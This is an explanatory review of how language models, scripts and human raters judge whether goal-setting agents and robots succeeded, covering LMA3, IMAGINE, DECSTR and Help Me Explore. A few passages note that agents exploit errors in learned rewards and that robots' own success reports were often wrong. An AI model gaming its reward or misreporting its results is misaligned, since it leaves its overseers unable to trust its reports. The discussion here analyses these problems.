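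### How wrong and how expensive was ChatGPT?

On 100 episodes that people had labelled, ChatGPT wrongly judged goals achieved 9% of the time and wrongly judged them not achieved 9% of the time. When successes are rare, this error rate is high enough to make most of its "achieved" verdicts wrong. Colas and colleagues also report how often the agent succeeds at goals sampled from its own 9,000, but ChatGPT scored those attempts, so the reported success rate includes its errors.

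A single yes-or-no error rate doesn't capture mistakes about timing. The agent stores its actions up to the step that ChatGPT marks as the success. In one of the worked examples in the prompts, the player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the example answer puts "cut a yellow potato" at step 84. If ChatGPT makes the same mistake, the stored sequence ends just before the cut. Because the agent prefers shorter sequences, it would keep this one over a correct sequence that is one step longer.

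The judge's prompt covers impossible goals, which IMAGINE's reward function could not distinguish from goals not yet reached. Its examples include "cook an omelet" in a game without omelets and a garbled goal, "do xx". The sample answers reject both and explain why.

Abstract goals such as "tidy up the kitchen" may have no exact standard for success. Du and colleagues asked a language model where misplaced household objects belong and compared its answers with those of a crowd of people. In four simulated rooms, the model approved between 50% and 87.5% of the places the crowd considered correct. Some disagreements were reasonable, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table.

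The LMA3 experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400 at 2023 prices. One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240, or 2.4 cents per episode. At that rate, the 96,000 episodes of an IMAGINE run would cost about $2,300. A person who needed 270 hours to describe those episodes would be cheaper only if paid less than $9 an hour.

LMA3 saved money by storing action sequences instead of training a neural network, so its skills work only in a kitchen that never changes. Colas and colleagues estimate that a policy that could handle varied scenes would need about a million episodes and cost about $22,400 per run. They suggest distilling the language model into a small reward function specific to the environment. This would be a classifier like those in LE2 and IMAGINE, but trained on examples labelled by a language model instead of a script.

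### What is a second check by the same model worth?

In LMA3, ChatGPT checks its own descriptions of what the agent did, because they may include invented achievements. The check helps less if ChatGPT makes the same mistakes when checking as when describing.

Suppose the describer lists ten goals, eight true and two invented, and the judge errs 9% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent of the describer's, it passes on average 7.3 of the true goals and 0.2 of the invented ones. About 98% of the stored goals are then true, up from 80% without the judge. If the judge repeats one of the describer's two mistakes, the share is 87%. If it repeats both, the share is 78%, slightly worse than with no judge, because the judge also discards some true goals.

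ChatGPT writes its descriptions with a setting that makes its output more random and judges them with one that makes it give its most likely answer. This gives some reason to expect different mistakes from the two queries, so the second should catch many careless slips. It can't be expected to catch a misreading of the game that both queries share. Each question also contains the describer's claim, and a model may accept what a question presupposes, as Liu et al. found with questions about physical actions.

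The 9% figure averages over 100 labelled episodes and doesn't separate out the goals that the same model had just proposed. An experiment could measure those separately by having people label only the descriptions ChatGPT itself produced and count how many false ones passed.

Results with Flamingo give some evidence that a model can help to check its own labels. Sumers and colleagues discarded the half of Flamingo's labels with the lowest confidence. With the 32-example prompt, this raised the agent's success from 52.9% to 78.6%, the best result from Flamingo's labels on this task. Without examples in the prompt, success rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, because Flamingo's confidence was then a much weaker predictor of whether its answer was right. This kind of self-check is useful when the model's low confidence predicts its errors, which a small sample of human labels could establish.

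This kind of check cannot recover goals the describer omitted, because the judge can remove goals from the describer's list but never adds any. The judge could not have found the goals that the exact script later found in LMA3's memory.

### Model partners since 2025

LMA3 depended on text, and in 2023 Colas and colleagues wrote that even the best vision-language models needed extra training before they could judge success in a particular environment. Since then, researchers have built similar loops that use images.

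*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent that plays 3D video games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model sets it tasks and another scores its attempts, which helped the agent learn new skills in environments it had never encountered. The agent is also a Gemini model, trained mostly on recordings of people playing, so it starts with far more knowledge than IMAGINE's agent did.

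Some of the agent's environments are photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates frame by frame as the agent moves. Unlike a game engine, these worlds keep no record of objects that a script could read, so a judge that works from images is close to the only option. The agent's improvement shows that Gemini's rewards were good enough to learn from in these tests, but not how often they were wrong. The SIMA Team still measured the agent in Minecraft with 50 tasks whose outcomes a program can check.

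For robots, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to relabel each failed attempt with the task the robot actually accomplished. Training on these relabelled attempts teaches the robot's policy skills that it can combine to solve the original task in fewer attempts. The model makes a constrained judgment instead of writing a free caption, much as IMAGINE does when it runs its reward function over 40 candidate goals. The trade-off is likely to be the same, with fewer invented descriptions but also fewer goals that nobody anticipated.

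The 9% figure for ChatGPT comes from a 2023 model that read text, and there is no single equivalent for judges that work from images. RoboReward found that the reliability of these judges varies widely with the robot and the scene, so a figure measured in one setting is a poor guide to another. Designers still write the checks for some recent autotelic agents, such as MAGELLAN.

| | Script | Trained captioner | Pre-trained language or vision-language model |
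|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs beforehand | The simulator's true state and a rule for every sentence | Examples that pair states with sentences, from people or from rewarded episodes | A text log or images, a prompt and often a few worked examples |
| What it omits | Everything outside its list | Everything except the one sentence it generates | Whatever the prompt doesn't draw out, such as dull goals in LMA3 |
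| How often it is wrong | Never by its own rules, though the rules can be wrong | 22% of instructions at the end of training in HIGhER; in Crafter, 11% of rewards missed and many false ones | ChatGPT on text: 9% of successes and 9% of failures; Flamingo on images: 23% to 45% of labels lacked the right name |
| What it costs | Designers' time for each goal, then almost nothing | 847 human captions in Crafter, or 1,000 successes before first use in HIGhER | No labelled training set, but about $240 per 10,000 episodes in LMA3 at 2023 prices |
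| Which goals it can express | A fixed list, such as 56 instructions in ACTRCE | Sentences like those in its examples; no negations or alternatives in HIGhER | Almost anything that a sentence can say about the log or image |

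## What do people contribute as judges of goal achievement?

No person took part in training LE2 or IMAGINE. Colas and colleagues call their simulated social partner a hard-coded surrogate for a human caregiver, and it is more thorough and consistent than any person could be. The evidence about people comes from work on other robots and simulated characters, most of which pursue goals that someone else gives them. In those projects, researchers asked people to watch recordings and describe or judge what happened, then trained a reward function on the answers. This tests whether people's descriptions and judgments can teach a machine to recognize success, but not how people would respond to an agent that picks its own goals.

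### Describing a robot's behaviour from video

The closest human counterparts to IMAGINE's partner are the crowd workers who described robot videos for *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021). The 3,000 short videos showed a real robot arm at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. They came from another project, in which the robot was learning by trial and error, and some of its behaviour was close to random. Nair and colleagues collected two descriptions of each video through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

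The form asked for a command, such as "Open the left drawer", so the software didn't have to convert a description into a goal. It also asked people to describe only what the robot had completed. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and failed, the right answer was "Reach to the marker" or "Grasp next to the marker". A failed attempt at one goal was therefore recorded as a success at an easier one, as in hindsight relabelling.

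The 6,000 answers contained 1,699 different sentences. Nair and colleagues then dropped the recordings for which annotators wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600 of the 3,000 recordings.

A viewer who writes one sentence about a recording leaves out most of what is true, so this system can't assume, as IMAGINE does, that goals the viewer didn't mention weren't achieved. Its classifier takes an image from the start of a recording, a later image and a sentence, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the sentence. The program creates examples of success by pairing a recording's sentence with images from its first and last quarters. It creates examples of failure without human labels, either by pairing the sentence with images from a recording that has a different sentence or by reversing the order of the images, so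 that a drawer going from open to closed counts as a failure of "open the drawer".

Using other recordings as examples of failure creates some wrong labels. The two most common sentences were "open the left drawer" (140 times) and "open left drawer" (101 times). The program treats them as different instructions, so recordings described by one can serve as failures for the other. At most 3,200 sentences remained after filtering, so at least about 3% of the failures for "open the left drawer" would show the robot opening the left drawer. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that the classifier still learned a useful reward.

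The robot predicted the images that would follow from different sequences of movements and chose the sequence that the reward function scored highest. Nair and colleagues tested it on five tasks, ten times each, and repeated the test after removing one component at a time.

| Version | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 66% |
| Without reversed images as failures | 36% |
| Without extra successes from the first and last quarters | 32% |
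| Without dropping "did nothing" recordings | 26% |

Each version had only fifty trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the complete version runs from about 52% to 78%, but the drops are still too large to be chance. People's sentences were useful only after the researchers discarded the doubtful ones and added failures that no person had described.

### Judging a goal that someone else set

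Other researchers gave people the goal and asked whether the agent had reached it. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used a simulated house in which one player, the setter, gives another, the solver, an instruction such as "bring me the book from the living room". Human raters watched recordings of solvers, both trained agents and people, and marked whether and when each one succeeded. If raters disagreed, the majority decided.

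The researchers cut 546,887 recordings into clips and paired each with a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo to answer these questions. The data included many failures because agents often failed and because clips that ended before the moment of success also counted as failures.

The model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it judges correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

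| Test recordings | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Model built for this environment |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings, familiar tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New agents, new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |

People score only about 88% on this measure because they disagree with each other, so the trained judge was nearly as good as a person on familiar tasks. But even after training on more than half a million labelled recordings, it was not much better than guessing on tasks with a new object, action or arrangement, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had used arcs and triangles. IMAGINE's reward function had a similar gap between described and held-out goals.

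The same researchers came closer to an exhaustive partner with a real robot that inserts and removes gears of three sizes. Human operators steered the robot through 101,789 demonstrations, and annotators labelled each one for all six tasks, so a recording of someone inserting the small gear also had a label for the large gear. Labelling all of the roughly 611,000 pairs of recording and task was feasible because there were only six tasks, compared with 192 for Playground's partner.

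On recordings like those in its training data, the fine-tuned Flamingo reached 94% to 96% balanced accuracy for inserting gears and 82% to 87% for removing them. Single-task models reached 97% to 99%. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues then trained robots to imitate only the demonstrations a judge had accepted. For the large gear, the single-task model was right 99.1% of the time and Flamingo 95.0%, but the resulting policies succeeded about equally often, 33% and 30% over 100 episodes.

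That result probably understates the harm that judging errors would do to IMAGINE. The robot imitated people's demonstrations, so even a wrongly accepted demonstration was a sensible movement. An agent that learns by trial and error gradually learns to do whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Marking progress and setbacks

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an agent by trial and error on human judgments in a simulated house. The agent first learned to follow requests by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings of the agent and clicked wherever it moved closer to its goal or further from it. When the request was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, they marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a setback.

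Human raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had a single rater. The setbacks they marked served as examples of bad behaviour, and the program added more by swapping in the wrong instruction or shuffling the agent's replies in about a third of the episodes.

The team did not treat the marks as rewards directly. They trained a model U that scores how well things stand after everything that has happened so far. If every mark between two moments t₁ and t₂ is positive, training minimizes

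−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes the later score above the earlier one. If every mark is negative, the two scores trade places, and if there are no marks, training keeps them close together. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, U(t + 1) − U(t). Before discounting, these rewards add up to the total change over the episode, so an agent that picks up the roll and drops it again should lose what it gained.

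In live sessions, people judged the finished agent successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human solvers. It did better than an agent trained by imitation alone. Another agent, trained on scripted rewards for six simple tasks, did well on the scripted tests but poorly when people gave the requests, because six fixed checks cover very little of what people ask for.

### How far do people agree?

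Unlike a script, people can give different verdicts on the same state. In the team's earlier paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), several raters judged the same recordings of human solvers, and 87.56% of the individual verdicts matched the majority verdict. This measure makes agreement look higher because each rater's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. With three raters, for example, it can't fall below two thirds.

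Raters did about as well against known answers. For *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the team mixed reference recordings into the raters' work and found that their balanced accuracy was close to 90%. The team also reviewed 100 attempts by human solvers that raters had marked as failures:

| What went wrong | Number of episodes |
|---|---|
| The player never attempted the task | 25 |
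| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the character | 2 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |
| The rater was too strict | 15 |
| The case was ambiguous | 15 |

The last three rows add up to 41. Human players succeeded in roughly 73% of attempts, so if the sample is typical, about one human attempt in nine got a failure mark that was wrong or debatable. Some raters rejected a row of objects because a potted plant lay on its side, and others rejected an episode because the solver typed something unnecessary in the chat. The review covered only failures, so it can't show how often raters wrongly accepted an attempt.

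These figures also affect how to interpret the accuracy of automatic judges. ChatGPT's 9% error rate as the judge in LMA3 amounts to a balanced accuracy of 91%, about the same as the raters' score on the reference recordings, although ChatGPT only had to read a text log. If each test label comes from one person, and people are right about nine times out of ten, a judge could be more accurate than the raters and still appear to be wrong in a tenth of cases.

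When successes are rare, most of a human rater's "achieved" verdicts can be wrong, as can ChatGPT's. If a goal is achieved in 5% of episodes and a rater errs 10% of the time, only about a third of the rater's "achieved" verdicts would be correct. A majority vote of three such raters, erring independently, would raise that share to about 65% but require three times as many ratings. Voting doesn't help if the raters share a misunderstanding.

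### What people mean by success

A scripted check is consistent, but it can still fail to match what a request means. To check whether an agent has lifted an object, a designer has to specify how high it must rise, and the right height may depend on the object. When the Interactive Agents Team asked people to perform six scripted tasks without telling them whether they had succeeded, they scored well but not perfectly. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* attributes this partly to a mismatch between people's idea of a finished task and the programmed one.

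When a human's label differs from a script's, the human isn't always wrong. If someone asks a robot to put a cup near them, their judgment of "near" is a better standard than a fixed distance. Two people may have different distances in mind, though, and a classifier trained on both people's labels will be uncertain about the distances in between. This matters less for an agent with one owner, which only has to learn what that person means. The disagreement figures come from pools of raters who judged other people's requests.

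Raters also have less information than a script, because they watch a video from the solver's point of view while the script reads the position and colour of every object from the simulator. In the review of failures, some ambiguous cases were about whether something was pink or off-white, or how many objects a room contained when some were out of sight. Some people who watched Nair and colleagues' videos couldn't tell what the robot was doing, even with three camera angles.

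A robot's own report of success isn't always reliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated episodes flagged as successes and finds that 238 of 500 object-transfer episodes and 159 of 500 insertion episodes were actually failures.

### Varied wording

IMAGINE's partner always describes a given outcome with the same sentence, but people phrase it in many ways. Nair and colleagues measured how this variation affects a robot's performance in a second experiment, a simulation in which a script described 50,000 episodes of random movement. They trained the robot on the script's sentences, then tested it on six commands, both in their original wording and in creative rephrasings by nine volunteers. For "turn faucet left", one volunteer wrote "Spin nozzle left".

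| | Original commands | Volunteers' wording |
|---|---|---|
| With a language model that had already trained on ordinary text | 56% | 46% |
| Same network, trained from scratch | 40% | 21% |

Pre-training cut the loss from 19 percentage points to 10. IMAGINE's language encoder resembles the second row, so "nozzle" would be as meaningless to it as "flower" was. Such an agent would need its human partner to stick to a small vocabulary or to use each synonym often enough for the agent to learn it separately.

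### People who teach while the agent learns

The raters in these projects judged recordings, usually with written rules about what to mark. Someone teaching a robot at home would respond as it acts, with no rules. In *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had untrained volunteers teach a simulated robot a new task by giving it rewards, to test whether people use rewards the way reinforcement learning assumes, with each one evaluating what the agent has just done.

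The volunteers departed from the theory in several ways. They used rewards to guide the robot's next actions as well as to judge its past ones. They gave more positive feedback than the theory predicts, possibly to motivate the robot. They also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Thomaz and Breazeal then altered the robot to suit these habits, and it learned significantly better.

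If people did the same with descriptions, IMAGINE's agent would learn the wrong rewards. Suppose the agent is moving towards a red cat and its partner says "you're getting the red cat!" as encouragement. The software would store the state as a success for "grasp red cat", although the agent hasn't touched the cat. Nair and colleagues asked people to speak only after the episode, and only about what the agent completed, which should prevent much of this.

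Even sincere feedback is hard to interpret if it takes the form of a score. Abramson and colleagues list three ways in which earlier researchers have read such scores:

- as a reward for the action just taken
- as a value, meaning an estimate of everything that will follow from it
- as an advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour

Whether a program treats feedback as a reward or as an advantage matters once the agent improves. Suppose a kitchen robot usually drops the knife on the floor. One day it puts the knife on the counter, and its owner says "good". A month later the robot usually puts the knife in the drawer, and when it leaves the knife on the counter, the owner says "no". The two remarks contradict each other if the program treats them as rewards. They are consistent as advantages, which compare an action with the robot's usual behaviour,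 because that behaviour has changed. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people's feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves.

A description avoids this problem because "You put the knife on the counter" is equally true on both days. This is a better reason to use descriptions than how easy they are to give, but it holds only if people keep describing the achievement after it stops impressing them.

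Asking raters to mark only progress or setbacks, as the Interactive Agents Team did, avoids arbitrary scales but introduces another distortion, because raters tend to judge what is happening at that moment. If they often mark leaving the bedroom as a setback, the agent may hesitate to leave even when it needs something from the kitchen. Abramson and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The team also noticed that human setters gave slightly easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes weak agents look better than they are. This habit may be useful for teaching, though, because it resembles how Playground's partner arranges each scene to suit the agent's goal.

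### Robot judges that need fewer human verdicts

Recent robot reward models get much of their training data without asking people to judge failures. *DenseReward* (2026) presents a reward model trained on 26,579 episodes, with a label for every frame. Its largest source is a simulator, where 9,923 of 12,481 episodes are failures (collisions, misses, falls or jitter). The labels for these failures are known in advance because a program causes them on purpose.

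*Robometer* (2026) uses a larger dataset, with more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot as well as videos of people. The dataset includes failed attempts by automated policies, which nobody labelled. Training combines scores for individual frames with comparisons between whole recordings.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model on 52,598 episode records to judge whether a robot had completed its instruction. On 268 held-out episodes from one model of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. That is higher than the raters' figures from the simulated house, but the tasks differ, and judging whether a robot arm has moved an object is probably easier than judging whether someone has arranged things in a circle.

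These models still depend on what people or programs counted as success when they collected the recordings. According to *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, large collections of robot demonstrations such as Open X-Embodiment and DROID include no labelled measure of annotation quality. A judge can therefore score well on such data partly by reproducing its mistakes.

Simulated failures also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. Easily obtained judgments on a fixed list of tasks can't give an agent new goals the way people's descriptions can.

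### How much labour would it take?

| | What people did | Amount | Where failures came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Wrote one sentence per video | 6,000 sentences on 3,000 episodes | Other videos and reversed images |
| Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, house | Marked success and its moment | 546,887 episodes | Failed attempts and clips before success |
| Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, gears | Marked success at six tasks | 101,789 episodes | The other tasks and moments before success |
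| Abramson and colleagues | Marked progress and setbacks | 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes | Setback marks and swapped instructions |

IMAGINE trains for about 96,000 episodes. If people wrote one description for each episode, they would write 16 times as many descriptions as Nair and colleagues collected, but would cover about a quarter as many episodes as Abramson and colleagues' raters marked. A large laboratory could pay for this much work, but one person could hardly do it.

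The DeepMind figures allow a rough estimate of how long a person would need to judge IMAGINE's episodes. Testing one agent in live sessions took about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or 183 hours. Rating recordings took less than a sixth of the human time, so rating each agent's 1,600 recordings took at most about 31 hours, or a little over a minute per recording. At that speed, one person would need around 1,800 hours to go through IMAGINE's episodes once, about a year of full-time work. Speaking the descriptions aloud would take at most 270 hours, so most of the time would go to watching and deciding. Playground's episodes are simpler than those in the simulated house, so a person could probably judge them faster.

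At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 1,800 hours would cost $27,000. Chen's model costs about $0.19 in computing time per 1,000 verdicts, not counting video preparation, so one verdict per episode would cost about $18. Even checking all 192 of Playground's goals after each episode would cost around $3,500.

A person might not have to describe every episode. Describing only the first 10%, which worked well in one of the Playground tests, would reduce the work to 9,600 episodes and perhaps 180 hours. But the partner in that test gave every true description, about six per episode, so a person who wrote one sentence per episode would supply far fewer examples of success.

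Early labels may also become outdated sooner outside Playground. Abramson and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on human judgments is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged, so it needs new labels as the agent changes. For the request to build a tower, they collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, then collected 66,000 more from that agent. The second round produced an agent that performed better than the first and scored higher than people on that task.

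Du, Konyushkova and colleagues' judge, by contrast, was as accurate on new agents as on familiar ones. But unlike IMAGINE's agent, those agents hadn't trained on their judge's verdicts, so they had no reason to exploit its errors. In a world of camera images, a person who described only the agent's first attempts would probably have to return to describe the behaviour that the reward function had wrongly encouraged.

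## Can an autotelic agent be taught, and what must the teacher do?

In LE2 and IMAGINE, the partner describes what the agent has already done. A teacher also tries to influence what the agent does next. In simulations, a few suggestions from a tutor are enough for a self-directed agent to learn things it never learns alone, but in those experiments the agent already had a correct way to check whether it had reached each goal. None of the systems below combines that kind of tutoring with a reward learned from descriptions.

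### Between instruction and free play

Sigaud and colleagues start from a conflict between autonomy and usefulness. An agent that decided everything without regard for anyone's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous, but one that needed orders at every step would hardly count as intelligent. They propose an agent that chooses its own goals but lets people influence the choice by teaching, either by shaping which goals it can represent or by changing how often it picks each one.

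Education research has a similar range, from direct instruction, in which a tutor sets the child's learning goals step by step, to free play, in which the child explores alone. In guided play, the child explores and a tutor steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. Sigaud and colleagues cite researchers who consider guided play the most efficient of the three. They compare direct instruction to interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person trains an agent through feedback, instructions or demonstrations, and free play to autotelic agents. They write that guided play has no counterpart in AI research.

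Their idea of good guidance draws heavily on a study in which a tutor helped 30 children build a pyramid. After the children had played briefly with the blocks, the tutor had to interest them in the task, keep them at it and stop them giving up in frustration. No child blindly copied the tutor's movements. The children imitated only what they could already do fairly well, so a demonstration mainly showed them which step came next.

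### The checklist

From such observations, Sigaud and colleagues derive 19 properties that make a learner teachable, and judge several kinds of agent against them. Three of the agents, IMAGINE and the block-stacking agents DECSTR and GANGSTR, set their own goals and have a tutor of some sort. GANGSTR comes with a tutoring procedure called Help Me Explore (HME).

| Property | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with HME |
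|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner: independence** | | | |
| Sets its own goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeps moving on to harder goals | yes | yes | yes |
| Uses old skills to learn new ones quickly | yes | yes | yes |
| Breaks goals into smaller ones | no | no | yes |
| **Learner: social awareness** | | | |
| Responds to social signals | yes | yes | yes |
| Is proficient in language | partly | partly | no |
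| Recognizes that someone is teaching it | no | no | no |
| Learns by watching others | no | no | no |
| **Learner: social inference** | | | |
| Has a model of the tutor | no | no | yes |
| Can reuse the tutor's guidance alone | no | no | yes |
| Works out what the tutor means from why the tutor chose a signal | no | no | no |
| **Tutor** | | | |
| Keeps the learner motivated | no | no | yes |
| Sets tasks just beyond what the learner can do alone | partly | partly | yes |
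| Designs demonstrations to be instructive | no | no | no |
| Has a model of the learner | no | no | yes |
| **Tutoring process** | | | |
| Tutor teaches through words, gaze or feedback | partly | no | partly |
| Tutor teaches by performing the task | no | no | no |
| Learner shows its understanding through words or questions | no | no | no |
| Learner shows its understanding by acting | yes | no | yes |

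IMAGINE fully has five of the properties, DECSTR has four, and GANGSTR with HME has eleven. IMAGINE scores low partly because its partner never tries to get the agent to pursue a particular goal, and nobody has tested whether the agent would follow an instruction.

None of the three recognizes the pedagogical signals, such as eye contact, pointing or exaggerated gestures, that people use to show a child that an action is meant as a lesson. A household robot without this ability couldn't tell whether someone was showing it where the knives go or just tidying up.

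Some of the verdicts are debatable. GANGSTR gets credit for modelling its tutor, but it only stores the goals its tutor proposed that it failed to reach. Nothing in its program represents what the tutor believes or wants. In the article's text, GANGSTR can learn from a tutor who performs the task, but in its table it cannot. The table fits the definition better, because HME's tutor only proposes goals and never touches a block. The credit for quick learning is relative, since DECSTR needed over a million episodes to master its goals.

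### DECSTR: skills first, words later

IMAGINE learns what sentences mean and how to act on them at the same time. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, separated the two. DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm in front of a red, a green and a blue block, and learns in this order:

1. The designers give the agent nine yes-or-no facts about the scene. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six record whether a given block is above another. The nine answers make up a configuration. There are 512 possible lists of answers, but only 35 of them are physically possible.
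2. The agent practises without language. It picks a configuration it has already come across and earns a reward when all nine facts match.
3. Once the agent is skilled, a scripted partner describes one change in each of 5,000 examples, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green".
4. A neural network trains on triples of starting configuration, sentence and final configuration. It learns to generate final configurations that would make the sentence true from that start.
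5. When someone gives the agent an instruction, the network proposes a configuration and the agent tries to build it. If it fails, the network can propose another.

During practice, the agent sorts its known configurations into five groups by when it discovered them, because easy ones tend to turn up first. It picks group i with probability

Pᵢ = (1 − Cᵢ)|LPᵢ| ÷ Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)|LPⱼ|,

where C is the recent success rate and LP, learning progress, is the recent success rate minus the earlier one. A group with C = 0.5 and LP = 0.2 has a weight of 0.1. A nearly mastered group with C = 0.95 and LP = 0.01 has a weight of 0.0005, so the agent picks it 200 times less often. Because the formula ignores the sign of LP, the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

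The partner also helps at this stage by setting the scene, as Playground's partner does. After 240,000 episodes, it starts 21% of episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and in half of them it puts a block in the gripper. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

DECSTR needed about 1.24 million episodes to reach an average success rate of 95% on the 35 configurations, but only 5,000 descriptions. The descriptions are about five words each, so a person could say them all in under three hours, compared with up to 270 hours for the descriptions in an IMAGINE run. The network that learns from DECSTR's descriptions trains in about two minutes on one processor.

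### Where do the language errors go?

In IMAGINE, a misunderstood sentence distorts the reward, and the policy trains on the mistake. In DECSTR, the reward is a fixed check of nine facts, and the agent finishes practising before it receives any sentences, so a misunderstood sentence can only make it choose the wrong target. If the network turns "put red close_to green" into a configuration in which blue is close to green, the agent builds that configuration and correctly detects that it has done so. The person gets the wrong result, but the policy doesn't get worse, and it can't learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

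A forgetful partner also does less damage, because the network trains only on what the partner says, and omissions don't count as negative examples. If the partner mentions that red is now above green but not that the two are also close, the network gets one fewer example of "close" but no false one. If the partner always left this out, the network could learn to exclude stacks when someone asks for two blocks to be close, which would make its targets less varied but not wrong.

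Akakzia and colleagues measured the network's precision, the share of proposed configurations that fit the sentence, and its recall, the share of all fitting configurations that turn up in 100 proposals. On average, 16.7 configurations fit a given start and sentence, but the training data contained only 3.4 of them. Precision was between 0.93 and 0.99 and recall between 0.90 and 0.95 over five tests, which included starts and sentences missing from the training data. The new sentences were fairly easy, though. "Put green on_top_of red" was missing, but the partner's list also includes "Put green above red", which means the same.

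When the researchers asked for each of the 102 changes, the agent succeeded 89% of the time at the first attempt, rising to 99% within five because it could switch to a different target. It could also combine instructions. For "and" it takes the configurations that fit both sentences, for "or" those that fit either, and for "not" the known configurations that don't fit. It succeeded on these combinations 74% of the time at the first attempt and 94% within five.

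For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that took sentences directly as goals and had a perfect reward, roughly IMAGINE without imagined goals or reward errors. It succeeded 76% of the time however many attempts it had, because it never learned to stack blocks. The comparison may be unfair, since the paper reports 14,000 training episodes for this agent, far fewer than for DECSTR. If that number is correct, the agent may have practised too little.

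In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers replaced the nine facts with exact target coordinates for each block. The agent learned block placement faster, reaching 95% after about 708,000 episodes, but it learned almost nothing from descriptions. Recall fell to between 0.02 and 0.06 on familiar sentences and to zero on new ones. A sentence such as "put red close to green" leaves most coordinates unspecified, and 5,000 examples were too few to learn which coordinates matter.

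DECSTR's advantages depend on the designers' choice of facts. It can't learn "hide the knife", because no combination of "close" and "above" expresses hiding. But the designers don't have to write a check for each goal. Nine facts cover 35 configurations of three blocks, and 30 facts cover about 70,000 configurations of five blocks.

### Help Me Explore: a tutor that proposes goals

In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), a tutor influences which goals the agent pursues, which DECSTR's partner doesn't do. The agent, GANGSTR, has five blocks and keeps a map of the configurations it has discovered, with links between those that differ by one block move. Each link has an estimated success rate, which starts at 0.5 and changes with experience. The agent estimates a route's chance of success by multiplying the rates along it. In tests, it therefore prefers a detour of three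 moves that each succeed 90% of the time, which has a 73% chance of working, to a route of two moves that each succeed 60% of the time, which has a 36% chance.

The tutor is a script with a map of every possible configuration and a list of the ones the agent has discovered. A tutored episode runs as follows:

1. The tutor proposes a frontier goal, which is a configuration that the agent has discovered and that lies one block move away from one it hasn't.
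2. If the agent reaches it, the tutor immediately proposes the undiscovered neighbour, called the beyond goal.
3. If the agent fails to reach the beyond goal, it stores the pair.

Suppose the agent can build a tower of three but has never built a tower of four. The tutor asks for the tower of three, then for the fourth block on top. In the remaining episodes, the agent chooses its own goals, and half of the time it rehearses a stored pair of goals like these. Once the agent has discovered every neighbouring goal, the tutor has nothing left to propose and stops.

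The tutor gives the agent a list of 30 facts rather than sentences, and the agent understands the list at once. The experiment therefore tests what a tutor should propose, without the difficulty of understanding language.

| Share of tutored episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never builds towers of four or five |
| 0.1% | Significantly better than no tutor |
| 0.2% | Masters all the kinds of configuration tested |
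| 5% and 20% | Learns faster than with 100% |
| 100% | Better than no tutor, but slower than 5% or 20% |

The tutor helped agents discover some configurations and master others. Agents without a tutor never came across a tower of four or five. They sometimes built two separate towers of two, or a pyramid beside a tower, but they didn't learn to do this reliably until a tutor began to propose it, starting from a nearby configuration they could already reach.

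Rehearsal is a large part of why so little tutoring could be enough. With 0.2% of episodes tutored and no rehearsal, the agents struggled. With 20% tutored and no rehearsal, they mastered the goals, but more slowly. With 20% and rehearsal, the tutor ran out of proposals about 30% of the way through training, so tutored episodes made up only about 6% of the total.

Akakzia and colleagues also tested whether the agent could do without a tutor if it chose its goals better. One method favoured goals whose value the agent was unsure of, and did no better than choosing at random. Another favoured groups of goals with the most learning progress. It did better than random choice, but the agent still couldn't master everything, and the designers had to define the groups. Learning progress, which Gaven and colleagues also use, helps an agent choose among the goals available to it, but a tutor can add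 goals that the agent wouldn't otherwise have found.

The tests covered only a small part of the 70,000 configurations. Each used 264 goals from 11 kinds of configuration that the researchers had picked because people could easily describe them, and each version had five runs. Sigaud and colleagues write that the advantage of a moderate share is reminiscent of guided play, but the resemblance is loose, since the experiment showed that one simulated arm learned to stack blocks faster when it chose most of its own goals.

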